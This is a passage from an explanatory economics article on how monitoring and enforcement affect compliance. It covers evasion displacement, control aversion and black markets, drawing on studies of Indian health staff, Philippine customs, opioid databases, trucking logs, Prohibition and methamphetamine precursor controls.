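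Attendance among medical staff still rose by 5.5 percentage points, or about 15%. The gain came from nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians, with no measurable change among doctors. Fingerprint readers with no penalties behind them should have had no effect if only the expected fine mattered. The junior staff may have expected deductions that never came, or they may have disliked having a superior see their absences. Local officers expected nurses to work 23 or 24 days a month but doctors only about 16, so doctors had less reason to be embarrassed about their absences.

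Officials also feared that strict enforcement would drive away doctors, because private practice paid better and a fifth of the centers already had an unfilled post for a doctor. The program's effect appeared to weaken in the last round of checks, as the program wound down. Karnataka then dropped it because it had not increased doctors' attendance, according to J-PAL's *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring*.

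### Does monitoring make people less willing to comply?

Monitoring may also do harm by signaling distrust. The best-known evidence is a laboratory game in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006). One player had 120 points and decided how many to give up for a second player, who received two points for each one. The second player could first impose a minimum or leave the choice free. With a minimum of 5 points, people gave about 12 on average, compared with 25 when the choice was left free. With a minimum of 20 the result reversed, and people gave about 25 with the minimum and 17 without it.

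Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the versions of the game with low and medium minimums in *Hidden Costs of Control*. They again found that some people gave less when controlled, but usually too few to cancel the benefit of the minimum. The game also differs from monitoring because nobody could break the minimum, so there were no violations to catch.

Research on electronic monitoring at work is closer to the question. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White, Tomczak and colleagues, 2022) pooled 94 samples covering more than 23,000 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and monitoring was associated with more stress. Workers had better attitudes where the monitoring was open and less invasive. *Stripped of Agency* (Thiel, Bonner, Bush and colleagues, 2023) used a survey and an experiment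 to study rule-breaking rather than performance. Monitored employees broke more rules, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct, but the effect was weaker among those who thought the monitoring was fair.

The Indian trials had mixed results. Teachers with cameras were as likely as those without to be teaching when a visitor arrived, and their pupils' test scores improved. During the first months of the nurses' trial, monitored nurses at single-nurse posts also came to work more often on unmonitored days.

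In Karnataka, by contrast, monitoring appeared to cause harms that the fingerprint readers did not record. Doctors and nurses at monitored centers were less satisfied with parts of their jobs. New junior staff were less likely to join these centers, which ended up with about 3% fewer of them. Women living nearby paid more to give birth and were less likely to know about the state benefits they were due. Dhaliwal and Hanna suspected that some staff were making up for the burden of monitoring by charging patients extra and keeping the patients' state benefits. They could not prove this, and part of the extra cost may reflect a shift toward larger hospitals. Birth weights rose in the same areas, so the program may have left patients better off overall.

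None of these field trials shows monitoring reducing compliance with the rule it was meant to enforce, except perhaps in the final weeks of the nurses' scheme. Control aversion seems most likely to matter for people who would have obeyed anyway, because they have much more goodwill to withdraw than people already looking for a way around the rule. Monitoring everybody to catch a few evaders therefore risks more of this harm than monitoring only likely violators.

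### Short trials, small stakes and amateur evaders

A trial's results can depend on when they are measured. If the nurses' trial had ended in October 2006, it would have shown that the scheme doubled attendance. The hake trial covered a single month, too short to show whether frequent inspection eventually succeeds, as the model predicts. Even the teachers' gain shrank to about half its original size. Four years after the cameras arrived, attendance was 72% in camera schools and 61% in the others.

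The stakes were also small. A teacher who skipped a day lost at most 50 rupees, a little over a dollar, and a vendor who gave up selling hake could sell another fish. With so little at stake, people used inexpensive methods of evasion, such as hiding fish in a cooler behind the stall, claiming it dated from August, or smashing a machine. People who stand to gain thousands of dollars from one breach can afford forged papers, middlemen and lawyers. In the inspection model, both their gain from a breach and their chance of hiding it may be far higher than a fish vendor's. Enforcers may also spend much more when the stakes are high, so we can't tell from these trials which side would gain the advantage.

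Breaches in the Indian trials were also as easy to trace to a person as those at a fish stall, because each teacher or nurse was supposed to be at a known place at a known hour. None of these trials tested whether monitoring can identify an unknown culprit.

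## Where does evasion go when one route is watched?

The Chilean trial could not show how many hake sales had moved to places and days without inspections. To measure displacement, researchers need data on the unwatched routes as well as the watched one. Several policy changes have supplied such data by accident. Each tightened monitoring for some people but not others, who can serve as a comparison group.

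### A loophole in Philippine customs

Importers owe duty on the value of their goods, so they gain by understating it. To catch this, the Philippine government paid private firms to check the value of shipments before they left the country of origin. Between November 1989 and February 1992, the checks covered only nine Asian countries and territories, including Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Shipments declared at less than $5,000 were exempt, so some importers split large consignments into small ones or declared a false value below the limit. The government lowered the limit without warning to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November.

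*Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang 2008) compares imports from the nine places with imports from everywhere else, using records of individual shipments. The table gives the share of import value that arrived by each route before the first change and after the second.

| | Nine places, before | Nine places, after | Everywhere else, before | Everywhere else, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments declared at $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
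| Shipments declared at under $500 | 0.25% | 0.30% | 0.11% | 0.14% |
| Shipments to export processing zones | 4.9% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 5.7% |

Export processing zones are areas where licensed manufacturers can import materials duty-free. The inspections did not apply there, so a dishonest importer could bring goods in through a zone and then sell them on the domestic market.

In Yang's regression estimates, the reform cut the share of imports using the small-shipment loophole by 1.7 percentage points and raised the share going to the zones by 2.7. Combined use of the three routes rose by 1 point, with a standard error of 1.3. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 3.5, so Yang could not rule out that total avoidance was unchanged.

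Importers adapted quickly. When the limit fell to $2,500, they declared a sharply higher share of goods from the nine places at between $500 and $2,500. That share dropped just as sharply six months later, when the limit fell to $500.

Customs records show where goods were going but not whether anyone evaded duty on them. Some manufacturers may have legally avoided duty by moving into a zone, and Yang had only anecdotal evidence that goods leaked from the zones into the domestic market. But the shift was larger for products with higher tariffs, which would not happen if importers only wanted to escape the delay of an inspection. For paper products, his estimates imply that a tariff 10 points higher would have moved another 1.6% of imports into the zones.

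The reform also lost money. Yang estimated that over 15 months the government gained about $25 million in extra duty and saved fees, spent $28 million on additional inspections and lost $33 million in duty to the zones. The figures are rough because he had to assume how much importers had been understating values, but the inspection spending and lost duty together were more than twice the gains.

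### How closing one route can increase evasion

Yang explained the result with a simple model in which each method of smuggling has a fixed cost, F, such as the cost of setting up a front company. It also has running costs, such as bribes and the risk of a penalty, that grow faster as the importer smuggles more. An importer who owes duty of T and smuggles a share s of the goods gains

sT − ks² − F,

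where a larger k means that running costs rise more steeply. The best share to smuggle is T/(2k), which gives a gain of T²/(4k) − F.

Suppose splitting shipments has no fixed cost and a k of 100, which stricter enforcement raises to 200. Smuggling through a zone has a fixed cost of 20 but a k of only 62.5, because customs officers barely look at duty-free goods. The table shows what two importers would do under each method.

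| | Importer who owes 100 | Importer who owes 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting shipments, before | smuggles 50%, gains 25 | smuggles 25%, gains 6.3 |
| Splitting shipments, after | smuggles 25%, gains 12.5 | smuggles 12.5%, gains 3.1 |
| Using a zone | smuggles 80%, gains 20 | smuggles 40%, loses 10 |

Before the reform, both importers split shipments. Afterwards, the smaller one still splits them but smuggles half as much, as the government wanted. The larger one moves to the zone and smuggles 80% of its goods instead of 50%. The reform costs it only 5, the difference between its best and second-best methods.

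Evasion can rise in this way only if the alternative is expensive to set up and cheap to run, since otherwise the importer would already have used it. Yang expected organized groups to be especially likely to switch because they can afford the setup cost. In his example, searches of airline passengers discourage lone drug couriers, but a group with more money can hide drugs in a shipping container of legal goods.

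### Another line on the same tax return

Ecuadorian firms had a much easier alternative. They owe tax on profit, which is revenue minus costs. The tax authority can independently estimate a firm's revenue from its business customers' reported purchases and from records of card sales, exports and bank interest. In 2011 and 2012, the authority emailed almost 8,000 notices asking firms to correct past returns that declared less revenue than these sources showed.

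*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) compared firms' tax returns before and after the notices. Between 11% and 19% of firms in each round filed a correction, and most of the rest ignored the request. By law, the authority could prosecute a firm for ignoring it only after delivering a written notice in person, which cost too much to do for thousands of firms.

Firms that raised their reported revenue admitted to roughly what the authority could already prove. In the two rounds of notices that gave the authority's estimate, they added 93 cents for every dollar of the gap between that estimate and what they had first reported. In an earlier round that mentioned a gap but not its size, they added only 36 cents.

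Firms that filed corrections raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every dollar of revenue they added. Taxable profit therefore rose by only 3.7 cents for each dollar of the revenue gap the authority had found. The notices brought in about $2 million in tax. If these firms had matched the authority's revenue figures and left their costs alone, they would have owed about $23 million more.

About 67,000 firms that received no notice provide a check on these results. Fewer than 1% of them amended an old return, and their average revenue, costs and tax did not change significantly.

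Some of the added costs may have been real. A firm that hides sales may also leave out the matching purchases so that it looks smaller and attracts less attention. Carrillo and colleagues found signs that some firms did this. But firms most often added to "Other Administrative Costs", a category that is hard to verify, and 28% of the firms that received notices had originally declared no revenue, which is unlikely to be an honest mistake. Only a full audit could separate real costs from invented ones, and the authority had turned to third-party data because audits were slow and expensive.

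### Prescription databases and heroin

When US officials monitor opioid painkillers to prevent misuse, the alternative people turn to may be more dangerous. A state prescription drug monitoring program is a database of patients' prescriptions for controlled drugs. Doctors and pharmacists can look up a patient before supplying an opioid, which helps them spot "doctor shopping", where someone obtains the drug from several doctors at once. Law enforcement agencies can also search the records. Kentucky started the first electronic version in 1999, according to NBER's *Intended and Unintended Health Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2022), and every state had a program by 2021.

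At first, few doctors checked the prescription databases. Buchmueller and Carey (2017), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, found that the databases reduced misuse among Medicare patients, who are older or disabled, only in states that required doctors to check them. In those states, the number of patients who got opioids from five or more doctors fell by 8%, and the number who used five or more pharmacies fell by 16%, according to Health Data Management's *Prescription databases can play a role in reducing opioid abuse*. Kc, Kim and Liu (2022), in *Electronic prescription monitoring and the opioid epidemic*, used differences in state policies to estimate that these requirements reduced opioid prescriptions by 6.1%.

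Kc and colleagues also found that the mandates pushed existing users toward more lethal illegal drugs such as heroin. *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy During the Opioid Epidemic* compared states that introduced electronic databases at different times. It found that doctors prescribed opioids to fewer patients but did not change the dose or duration for those they continued to treat. Long-term users who lost their supply got prescriptions from doctors in other states or turned to heroin, and heroin overdoses rose sharply.

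Evidence is mixed on whether prescription-monitoring databases raised or lowered deaths overall. Buchmueller and Carey, quoted in the Cato Institute's *Do Opioid Restrictions Reduce Opioid Poisonings?*, found no statistically significant effect on opioid poisonings among Medicare patients. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* linked mandatory databases to about 520 fewer deaths per 300 million people from natural opioids and 120 fewer from methadone. Policies that widened access to the databases had similar results, but were also followed by about 380 more deaths per 300 million people from synthetic opioids.

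That increase may have had little to do with the databases. In the same analysis, overdose deaths rose by about 1,340 per 300 million people after states made it easier to obtain naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. Naloxone probably didn't cause a rise that large. More likely, states adopted both kinds of policy while deaths were already climbing, as illegally made fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, spread through the drug supply.

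Some long-term users probably switched to heroin, since two analyses that compared states over time both found this. It is much less clear whether the harm to them outweighed the benefit to people who avoided dependence because they never received the pills. The databases may also have hurt some patients who did not turn to illegal drugs. *Opioid deprescribing*, a review of these policies, reports that database checks can strain trust between doctors and patients and leave pain undertreated.

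### Truck drivers who worked less and drove faster

Federal rules limit how many hours US truck drivers can work, because tired drivers are dangerous. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. Since December 18, 2017, nearly all trucks have had to carry an electronic logging device that records driving time. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

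Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, tested this with data from millions of roadside inspections. They used eight large carriers as the comparison group because these had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. Violations of the hours rules at carriers with a single truck fell by 43%, but unsafe driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26%, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. Crashes among small carriers did not fall relative to the large ones and may have increased.

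Drivers probably sped up to protect their income. Most for-hire drivers' pay depends on how much they haul or how far they drive, so a strict limit on hours cuts their pay unless they go faster. The device made extra hours harder to hide, but drivers who sped were no more likely than before to meet a police officer. Research links fatal truck crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue, so a modest shift from long hours to speeding could cancel the safety gain.

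Steve Bryan, the head of the data firm Vigillo, disputed part of this in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, saying that speeding violations had fallen dramatically across the industry. He compared the eight months before April 2018, when regulators began enforcing the mandate strictly, with the eight months after. But drivers already had to use the devices for more than three of his "before" months, and industry-wide totals provide no comparison group. Both findings could also be true, because Scott and colleagues found the increase in unsafe driving among small carriers.

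The mandate did not end violations of the hours rules either. In *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an early account of the research in MH&L News, Scott and colleagues reported that inspectors found intentional violations in 10.6% of inspections of independent drivers before the mandate. The rate fell to 8.0% in the first months and 6.0% under strict enforcement, then leveled off. The researchers suggested that drivers who rarely meet an inspector may still find it worthwhile to break the rules.

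Some drivers now evade the rules through the logging device itself. In November 2026, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration removed 121 models from its list of registered devices. Officials found that drivers using some of them could phone a support line and have their driving time wiped while on the road, according to Land Line's *A ‘historic’ crackdown*. Other devices uploaded false logs during a roadside inspection. If this was already common in 2018, the measured improvement in compliance overstates the real one, because inspectors rely on the logs to spot violations of the hours rules.

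Removing an electronic logging device from the FMCSA's list of registered devices may not keep its maker out of the market. FreightWaves' *3 of today's 10 FMCSA-revoked ELDs had already been pulled once* (2026) describes a company that lost its registration for one model, OTL100, but had another, OTL101, on the list until the agency revoked it eight months later. Another company changed its name from Evo to Ev and registered its next device under the next consecutive identification number.

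### Why street crime often stays put

Studies of ordinary crime have generally found much less displacement. Police often concentrate on hot spots, the few blocks and street corners where much of a city's crime takes place, and reviews of these programs have found that displacement is often partial or absent. Yang described earlier research on crime in similar terms, citing a study by DiNardo and Lemieux that found raising the legal drinking age caused only a small shift from alcohol to marijuana.

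Places near a watched one sometimes improve too. Seattle reported 18% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians or cyclists at 17 speed camera sites and 5% fewer on 100 adjacent stretches of road, according to *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026). Drivers may have slowed down near the cameras because they weren't sure exactly where they were. But the paper also cites research in which drivers braked for a camera and sped up after passing it. Seattle's totals also don't show how much of either decrease the cameras caused.

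Offenders may have good reasons not to move. A street robber depends on knowing a neighborhood, its escape routes and the people who walk through it. A drug dealer's corner is valuable because customers know where to find it. Many other offenses happen because an opportunity came up, and if police remove it, the person may not look for another.

Displacement is also easy to miss. Suppose that extra patrols prevent 100 crimes on one block and that half of them move to 20 surrounding blocks with 50 crimes each. Crime on the surrounding blocks rises from 1,000 to 1,050, a 5% increase that could pass for ordinary fluctuation. A researcher who looks only for crime moving to nearby streets will also miss offenders who switch to a different crime, such as fraud. Still, these limits don't explain every finding of little displacement. In a 2017 study, Blattman and colleagues found that property crime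 moved to nearby streets, which shows that researchers can detect displacement when enough crime moves.

### What determines how much moves

Switching was much easier in some of these cases than in others. An Ecuadorian firm only had to report higher costs on a form, and these offset 96% of the added revenue. Speeding needs no preparation either, and someone who meets a blocked website can often open another within seconds. But a smuggler needed a licensed firm in an export processing zone, and a patient who lost a prescription had to find a dealer and accept a greater risk of death. As one might expect, the evidence of a switch to heroin concerns people who were already using opioids.

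More people will pay that cost when the activity is more valuable. In the Philippines, displacement rose with both the tariff and the volume of imports. This suggests that a ban on something highly profitable will lead to more displacement than the ban on hake, where vendors could earn a living from other fish. Fixed costs also take time to recover, so a short study may record the fall on the watched route and miss the later rise elsewhere.

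Watching more routes may not help much until the last good one closes. An evader with four equally good methods loses nothing if the authorities shut three of them. The same problem arises when only some tax havens agree to report bank deposits. Enforcers can get around it by monitoring a point that all the routes share, or by changing the rule so that fewer routes exist. Carrillo and colleagues suggested letting firms deduct only costs that the tax authority can easily verify, although this would also penalize honest firms whose real costs are hard to document. States can share prescription records, which makes it harder for people to doctor-shop across state lines but doesn't stop them from switching to heroin.

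Closing more routes of evasion makes monitoring more intrusive. For example, a logging device that recorded truckers' speed as well as their hours would address speeding, but it would give regulators a more detailed record of each driver's day.

Even a small amount of displacement can do more harm than the original activity. If a fraction d of the activity that enforcement stops moves to an alternative h times as harmful, total harm falls only when

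d × h < 1.

A policy that restricts pills saves no lives if one in ten of the people who stop misusing them switches to a drug ten times as deadly. But enforcement can be worthwhile even if all of the activity moves, as when police push drug dealing away from a school to a place with fewer children.

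## When does monitoring feed a black market?

People who lose a legal source of something they want may turn to a black market. Some American patients who lost their opioid prescriptions, for example, bought heroin from dealers. Closer monitoring can shrink such a market or bring its sellers more money, depending largely on how much buyers cut back when prices rise.

In the textbook account, enforcement raises sellers' costs. Dealers who face a greater risk of arrest or of losing stock charge more, and those who find the risk too great leave, so the price rises. The effect on the market then depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1%.

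Suppose people buy 1,000 packs of a banned good each week at $10 a pack, and a crackdown raises the price by 20%, to $12.

| | Elasticity of −0.5 | Elasticity of −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Packs sold | 900 (down 10%) | 700 (down 30%) |
| Sellers' revenue | $10,800 (up 8%) | $8,400 (down 16%) |

People use less of the good in both cases. But when demand is inelastic, as in the first column, sellers as a group take in more money than before the crackdown. Estimates for illegal drugs and tobacco usually fall in the inelastic range.

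Part of the extra revenue compensates sellers for extra risk, so they gain less than the full 8%. But the full amount still gives rivals more to fight over and can pay for bribes and better hiding places. The higher price also makes the remaining sellers harder to deter, as in the inspection model of the Chilean fish markets.

### Why the prediction can fail

The textbook account does not fit the history of cocaine well. The US price of cocaine for small buyers fell from about $450 per pure gram in 1981 to below $200 by 1994, while annual federal spending on drug enforcement rose almost sevenfold between 1981 and 1998. Prieger and Kulick (2015) argued in *Violence in Illicit Markets* that the standard predictions "are not unequivocal", even without unusual assumptions. The tobacco company Altria funded their work under a contract, but they said it had no editorial control.

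One reason is that enforcement can frighten buyers as well as sellers. Suppose the price in the example still rises to $12, but buyers now also fear arrest and treat the risk as an extra $3 a pack. They behave as if the price were $15, 50% higher than before. With an elasticity of −0.5, they buy 25% less, and sellers take in $9,000 instead of $10,000. If buyers are frightened enough, the street price can fall too.

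People may also be more likely to buy a banned good when many others do, because they see less reason to abstain and the police are less likely to catch any one buyer. A crackdown that drives away some buyers can then drive away others, which makes black-market revenue less likely to rise.

In Prieger and Kulick's models, enforcement against suppliers raises revenue when many sellers offer the same product, but lowers it when a few large sellers dominate. The drop is easiest to explain for a single seller, who would already have raised the price to the point where any further increase would reduce revenue.

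They recommended choosing assumptions to suit each market. For a ban on menthol cigarettes, they expected sellers to compete and enforcement to target mostly suppliers. They therefore predicted more revenue and more violence, unless legal e-cigarettes drew enough smokers away.

Enforcement can lead to violence even when it doesn't raise revenue. Arresting an established dealer reopens competition for that dealer's territory, and a seller already hiding from the police has less to lose by committing another crime. Prieger and Kulick cite two systematic reviews in which nearly all the studies linked drug enforcement to more violence.

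### Alcohol in the United States

From 1920 to 1933, US federal law banned making, transporting and selling nearly all alcoholic drinks. People could still keep alcohol at home for themselves, their families and their guests, so suppliers bore most of the legal risk.

Nobody has sales figures for alcohol during Prohibition, because consumption had been measured from taxes on the legal industry, which no longer existed. The United States had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none a decade later. Researchers therefore infer how much people drank from the effects of drinking, such as deaths from cirrhosis (a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause), admissions to mental hospitals and arrests for drunkenness.

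Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated that consumption first fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% within several years. It was virtually unchanged just after Prohibition ended, and only later returned to roughly its pre-Prohibition level.

Cirrhosis deaths and drunkenness arrests can be misleading measures of drinking. Cirrhosis deaths fall soon after consumption does, because the liver partly recovers when someone stops drinking, but new heavy drinking can take decades to kill. Deaths may therefore stay low even after drinking rises again. Arrests respond faster but also depend on how strictly the police treat drunkenness.

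*The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, by Dills, Jacobson and Miron, estimates that Prohibition reduced arrests by 20–30% in 1920–22 and had roughly no effect on them in 1923–25. It uses arrest counts that two campaign groups, one for Prohibition and one against it, collected from hundreds of police departments. Arrests from 1923 were still 36–52% below their pre-1918 average, but they had been falling for eight years by 1920, and the paper attributes much of the decline to other causes, including higher alcohol taxes and a changing population.

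Other estimates range from a small increase in drinking to a large and lasting fall. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by about 10–20%. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that its effect on drinking was modest and possibly even positive. *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (Blocker, 2006) reported that after Repeal, Americans drank 1.2 gallons of pure alcohol per person each year, less than half the level before Prohibition. The Great Depression had also left them with less money for drink, so Prohibition may not explain the whole fall.

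Mortality studies give Blocker's side some support. Law and Marks (2020), in *Did Early Twentieth‐Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, found that the prohibition laws of 1900 to 1920 significantly reduced mortality, once they corrected for when enforcement actually began and which counties were already dry. VoxEU's *Legalise it* reports that infant deaths rose after Repeal by more than other deaths fell.

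Prohibition also changed what people drank. Whiskey was easier to hide than beer because it is less bulky. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* reports that the price of beer rose by more than 700% and that of spirits by only 270%. It also says that Americans drank more spirits than before. Blocker agrees that spirits made a dramatic comeback, but says that people still drank less of them than before.

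Much of the disagreement about how far Prohibition reduced drinking concerns the later 1920s. Both the arrest figures and Miron and Zwiebel's broader estimates show a sharp initial fall, but the estimated size of the lasting reduction depends on which proxy researchers trust and what else they adjust for.

### Methamphetamine and cold medicine

Illegal distillers during Prohibition needed only sugar or grain. Most US methamphetamine labs need pseudoephedrine or ephedrine, which are used in common cold medicines and can be made only in large industrial plants. This gives the authorities a chokepoint that Prohibition agents lacked.

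*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) studied a government effort in mid-1995 to cut off the supply of ingredients for methamphetamine. The drug's price tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50%, and methamphetamine use among arrestees fell by 55%. The study found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The price returned to its original level within four months, and purity and hospital admissions were close to their original levels within eighteen months.

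Producers recovered partly because the rules had gaps. A 1988 federal law covered the ingredients as bulk powder but not as tablets. Later laws covered more products but exempted tablets in blister packs. Producers switched each time to whatever was still unregulated and ended up using ordinary cold medicine.

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited sales of medicines used to make methamphetamine, and most of them also required buyers to show identification. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared states that acted at different times. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine labs by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. The paper found no evidence that they changed the drug's price, positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals, or arrests.

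Imports can explain both results. *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, cites a Drug Enforcement Administration estimate that Mexican trafficking organizations made about 80% of the methamphetamine Americans used. If their share was similar when the laws took effect, a 25% cut in the remaining 20% would have reduced the total supply by only 5%, which traffickers could easily replace.

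Some states then replaced paper logbooks with a shared electronic system that checks each buyer's purchases while they wait and blocks any sale above the legal limit. In 2011, the system blocked the sale of more than 480,000 boxes in 11 states, about 3% of the boxes customers tried to buy.

Producers responded by "smurfing", which means recruiting many people to each buy the legal amount and then pooling the boxes. Recruits included students, homeless people and the elderly. A box bought for $7 or less could be resold for $30 to $100. The system doesn't block these purchases because each one looks legal. False IDs made smurfing even harder to detect. One group of at least eight people in Tennessee used more than 70 false IDs over nine months, and the system stopped only one of their purchases. People can evade any per-customer limit in the same way, including limits on accounts for AI models.

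Blocking sales also deprived the police of a source of leads. Officers in Indiana and Tennessee had used earlier systems to identify people who bought too much and to get search warrants. Once the new system prevented such purchases, those people no longer stood out.

Kentucky began tracking pseudoephedrine sales electronically in June 2008. Police there reported 442 methamphetamine lab incidents that year and 1,758 in 2011. The rise doesn't prove that tracking failed, because a new method of making the drug in a single plastic bottle had spread at the same time, and the purchase records may have helped police find more labs. But incidents fell in Oregon and Mississippi after those states required a prescription for pseudoephedrine, a change that GAO says appears to have helped. Recruiting a doctor to prescribe the medicine is harder than recruiting a homeless person to buy it. Even so, Cunningham,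 Finlay and Stoecker found no evidence that Mississippi's law affected methamphetamine prices, and warned that production may move to other states.

Research on ingredient controls outside this episode is mixed. Giommoni reviewed twelve studies by James K. Cunningham and his team, which linked such controls to lower purity, higher prices and fewer people seeking treatment. In the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated, *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that organized crime became more involved after the country regulated the ingredients, and that poisonings did not clearly fall.

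### Smuggled cigarettes

Because cigarettes are legal, smugglers can buy them instead of making them in secret. Prieger, Kulick and Kleiman (2016) explain in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, also funded by Altria, that most of the illegal US trade consists of genuine brands that people buy in low-tax states and sell in high-tax ones. At the time, the state tax on a pack was 17 cents in Missouri and $4.35 in New York, and New York City added another $1.50. The tax gap between Virginia and New York City was $55.50 a carton, so a smuggler with 1,000 cartons in a van avoided $55,500 in tax.

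Estimates of the illegal share of the national cigarette market ranged from 3.9% to 8.5%, with some as high as 21%. The higher figures include legal avoidance, such as driving to a cheaper state to stock up. In New York State, one estimate put avoidance and evasion together at 45% of the cigarettes people smoked. The black market's share can therefore be far above the national average in the states with the highest taxes.

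The trade in smuggled cigarettes has involved much less violence than the trade in hard drugs. Shopkeepers sell the cigarettes indoors alongside other goods and can call the police if someone robs them. Crack dealers on street corners in the 1980s armed themselves because they could not call the police. The difference suggests that violence depends on how people trade as well as on how much money they make.

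Prieger and colleagues also argue that enforcement works better before a black market has grown. Suppose police can arrest 100 sellers a year. If 500 people sell smuggled cigarettes, each faces a 20% risk of arrest. That may persuade many to stop, which would raise the risk for the rest. If there are 5,000 sellers, the risk is 2% and the same effort deters almost nobody. An agency that expects a higher tax to attract smugglers should therefore step up enforcement before the tax takes effect.

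### What police operations did to drug markets

A dramatic police success may change little if a market has already grown large. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC, 2025) reviewed six disruptions to drug markets, including the collapse of the Beltrán-Leyva cartel in Mexico, the dissolution of the FARC guerrillas in Colombia, and the police operation against Sky ECC, an encrypted phone service that criminals used in the Netherlands. None had a demonstrable lasting effect on drug markets, locally or globally.

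The Sky ECC case is especially relevant because reading people's private messages is one of the most intrusive forms of monitoring. Such cases can produce a burst of seizures, but seizures usually fall again as traffickers adapt. In places with weak governments, enforcement often made violence worse.

The six cases have no comparison group, so the review can't rule out that the markets would have grown faster without the operations. It also measures success by the size of the drug market, though GI-TOC sees a role for enforcement in preventing impunity and in stopping any one criminal group from becoming dominant.

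### Following the money

Authorities can watch what sellers do with the proceeds instead of watching the goods. Criminals launder money by making it look like lawful income, often through a bank. Governments therefore fine banks that fail to carry out know-your-customer checks or report suspicious transactions. But banks, like the data centers that vet users of AI chips, earn money from the customers they are supposed to report.

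Larger fines can make banks' reports less useful. Jones Ritten, Bastian and Phillips cite work by Takáts showing that banks facing heavy penalties for missing a case may report almost anything, which makes the important reports hard to find among the trivial ones.

Authorities probably seize only a tiny share of illegal cash. Jones Ritten and colleagues cite an estimate that illegal cash flows amount to 2–5% of world GDP each year. In 2020, a US share proportionate to its GDP would have been about $420 billion at the low end of that estimate. US authorities seized nearly $600 million in illegal drugs and related assets that year, or about 0.14% of the $420 billion. The comparison is crude because nobody can measure the cash flows directly and the seizures include drugs as well as money.

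Jones Ritten and colleagues also tested in a laboratory where in an illegal market seizures reduce trade most. In each of 36 sessions, four buyers and four sellers bargained over an unnamed good for real money. Sellers had to pay for their goods before they could sell them. Depending on the session, each unit or each token of profit had a 20% chance of being lost at a particular stage.

| Where losses occurred | Units traded, after losses | Change |
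|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 14.66 | – |
| Production | 12.51 | −15% |
| Sale | 10.01 | −32% |
| Buyers' profits | 13.61 | −7% |
| Sellers' profits | 15.03 | not significant |
| Both sides' profits | 15.90 | +8% |

Seized goods account for some of the 32% fall, but sellers also produced 22% fewer units when their goods could be seized at the point of sale. Seizures during production did not make them produce less.

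Taking profits did so little because sellers could still expect to make money. If a good costs 60 to make and sells for 70, a seller with a 20% chance of losing the profit of 10 still makes 8 on average. With a 20% chance of losing the good itself, the seller loses 4 on average (0.8 × 70 − 60 = −4) and is better off not making the sale.

The experiment took only profits, but police who find a suitcase of drug money take all of it, including the part that paid for the drugs. A 20% chance of losing all 70 would leave the seller with −4 on average, the same as if the goods were at risk instead. The experiment also left out the cost of finding a new way to launder money. It shows that taking only profits is a weak deterrent, but it probably understates how much seizing cash can deter sellers. At a seizure rate anywhere near 0.14%, though, neither kind of seizure would deter many people.

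### Which black markets last

A black market is more likely to last when buyers will pay much more than the good costs to supply and have no legal substitute they like as much. It also needs a source that enforcers can't easily close. Mexican producers were such a source for American methamphetamine users, as low-tax states were for New York's smokers.

Sellers benefit when a good is easy to hide. Midgette and Reuter (2024) argue that synthetic drugs are harder to police than plant-based ones because they are cheap and difficult to detect, and producers can choose among many starting chemicals. Sellers had few such advantages under Chile's hake ban, since it lasted only a month and shoppers could buy another fish.

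As with displacement, a restriction can succeed despite leaving a black market behind, as long as total harm falls. If Miron and Zwiebel are right, Americans in the later years of Prohibition drank about 65% as much as before. Each remaining drink would have had to be more than 1.5 times as harmful to cancel that gain, including harm from poisonous liquor and gang violence. Limits on cold medicine may have been worthwhile even though methamphetamine use did not change, because home labs cause fires and leave toxic waste. The DEA spent over $142 million cleaning up drug labs between 2002 and 2012.

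Seizure counts can't show whether total harm has fallen. New Zealand's police and customs have reported record drug seizures every year since 2019, yet methamphetamine prices have dropped across the country, according to The Spinoff's *The price of meth has been plunging in NZ*. Prices and purity are more informative, since a real shortage should raise the price of a pure gram. Midgette and Reuter complain that the US government makes little effort to collect such data, and want it to restore researchers' access to the DEA's price and purity records.

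## Can the records that monitoring produces be trusted?

Seizure counts are hard to interpret even when the police report them honestly. Many other monitoring records come from people who face a penalty if the numbers look bad, or from auditors those people pay.

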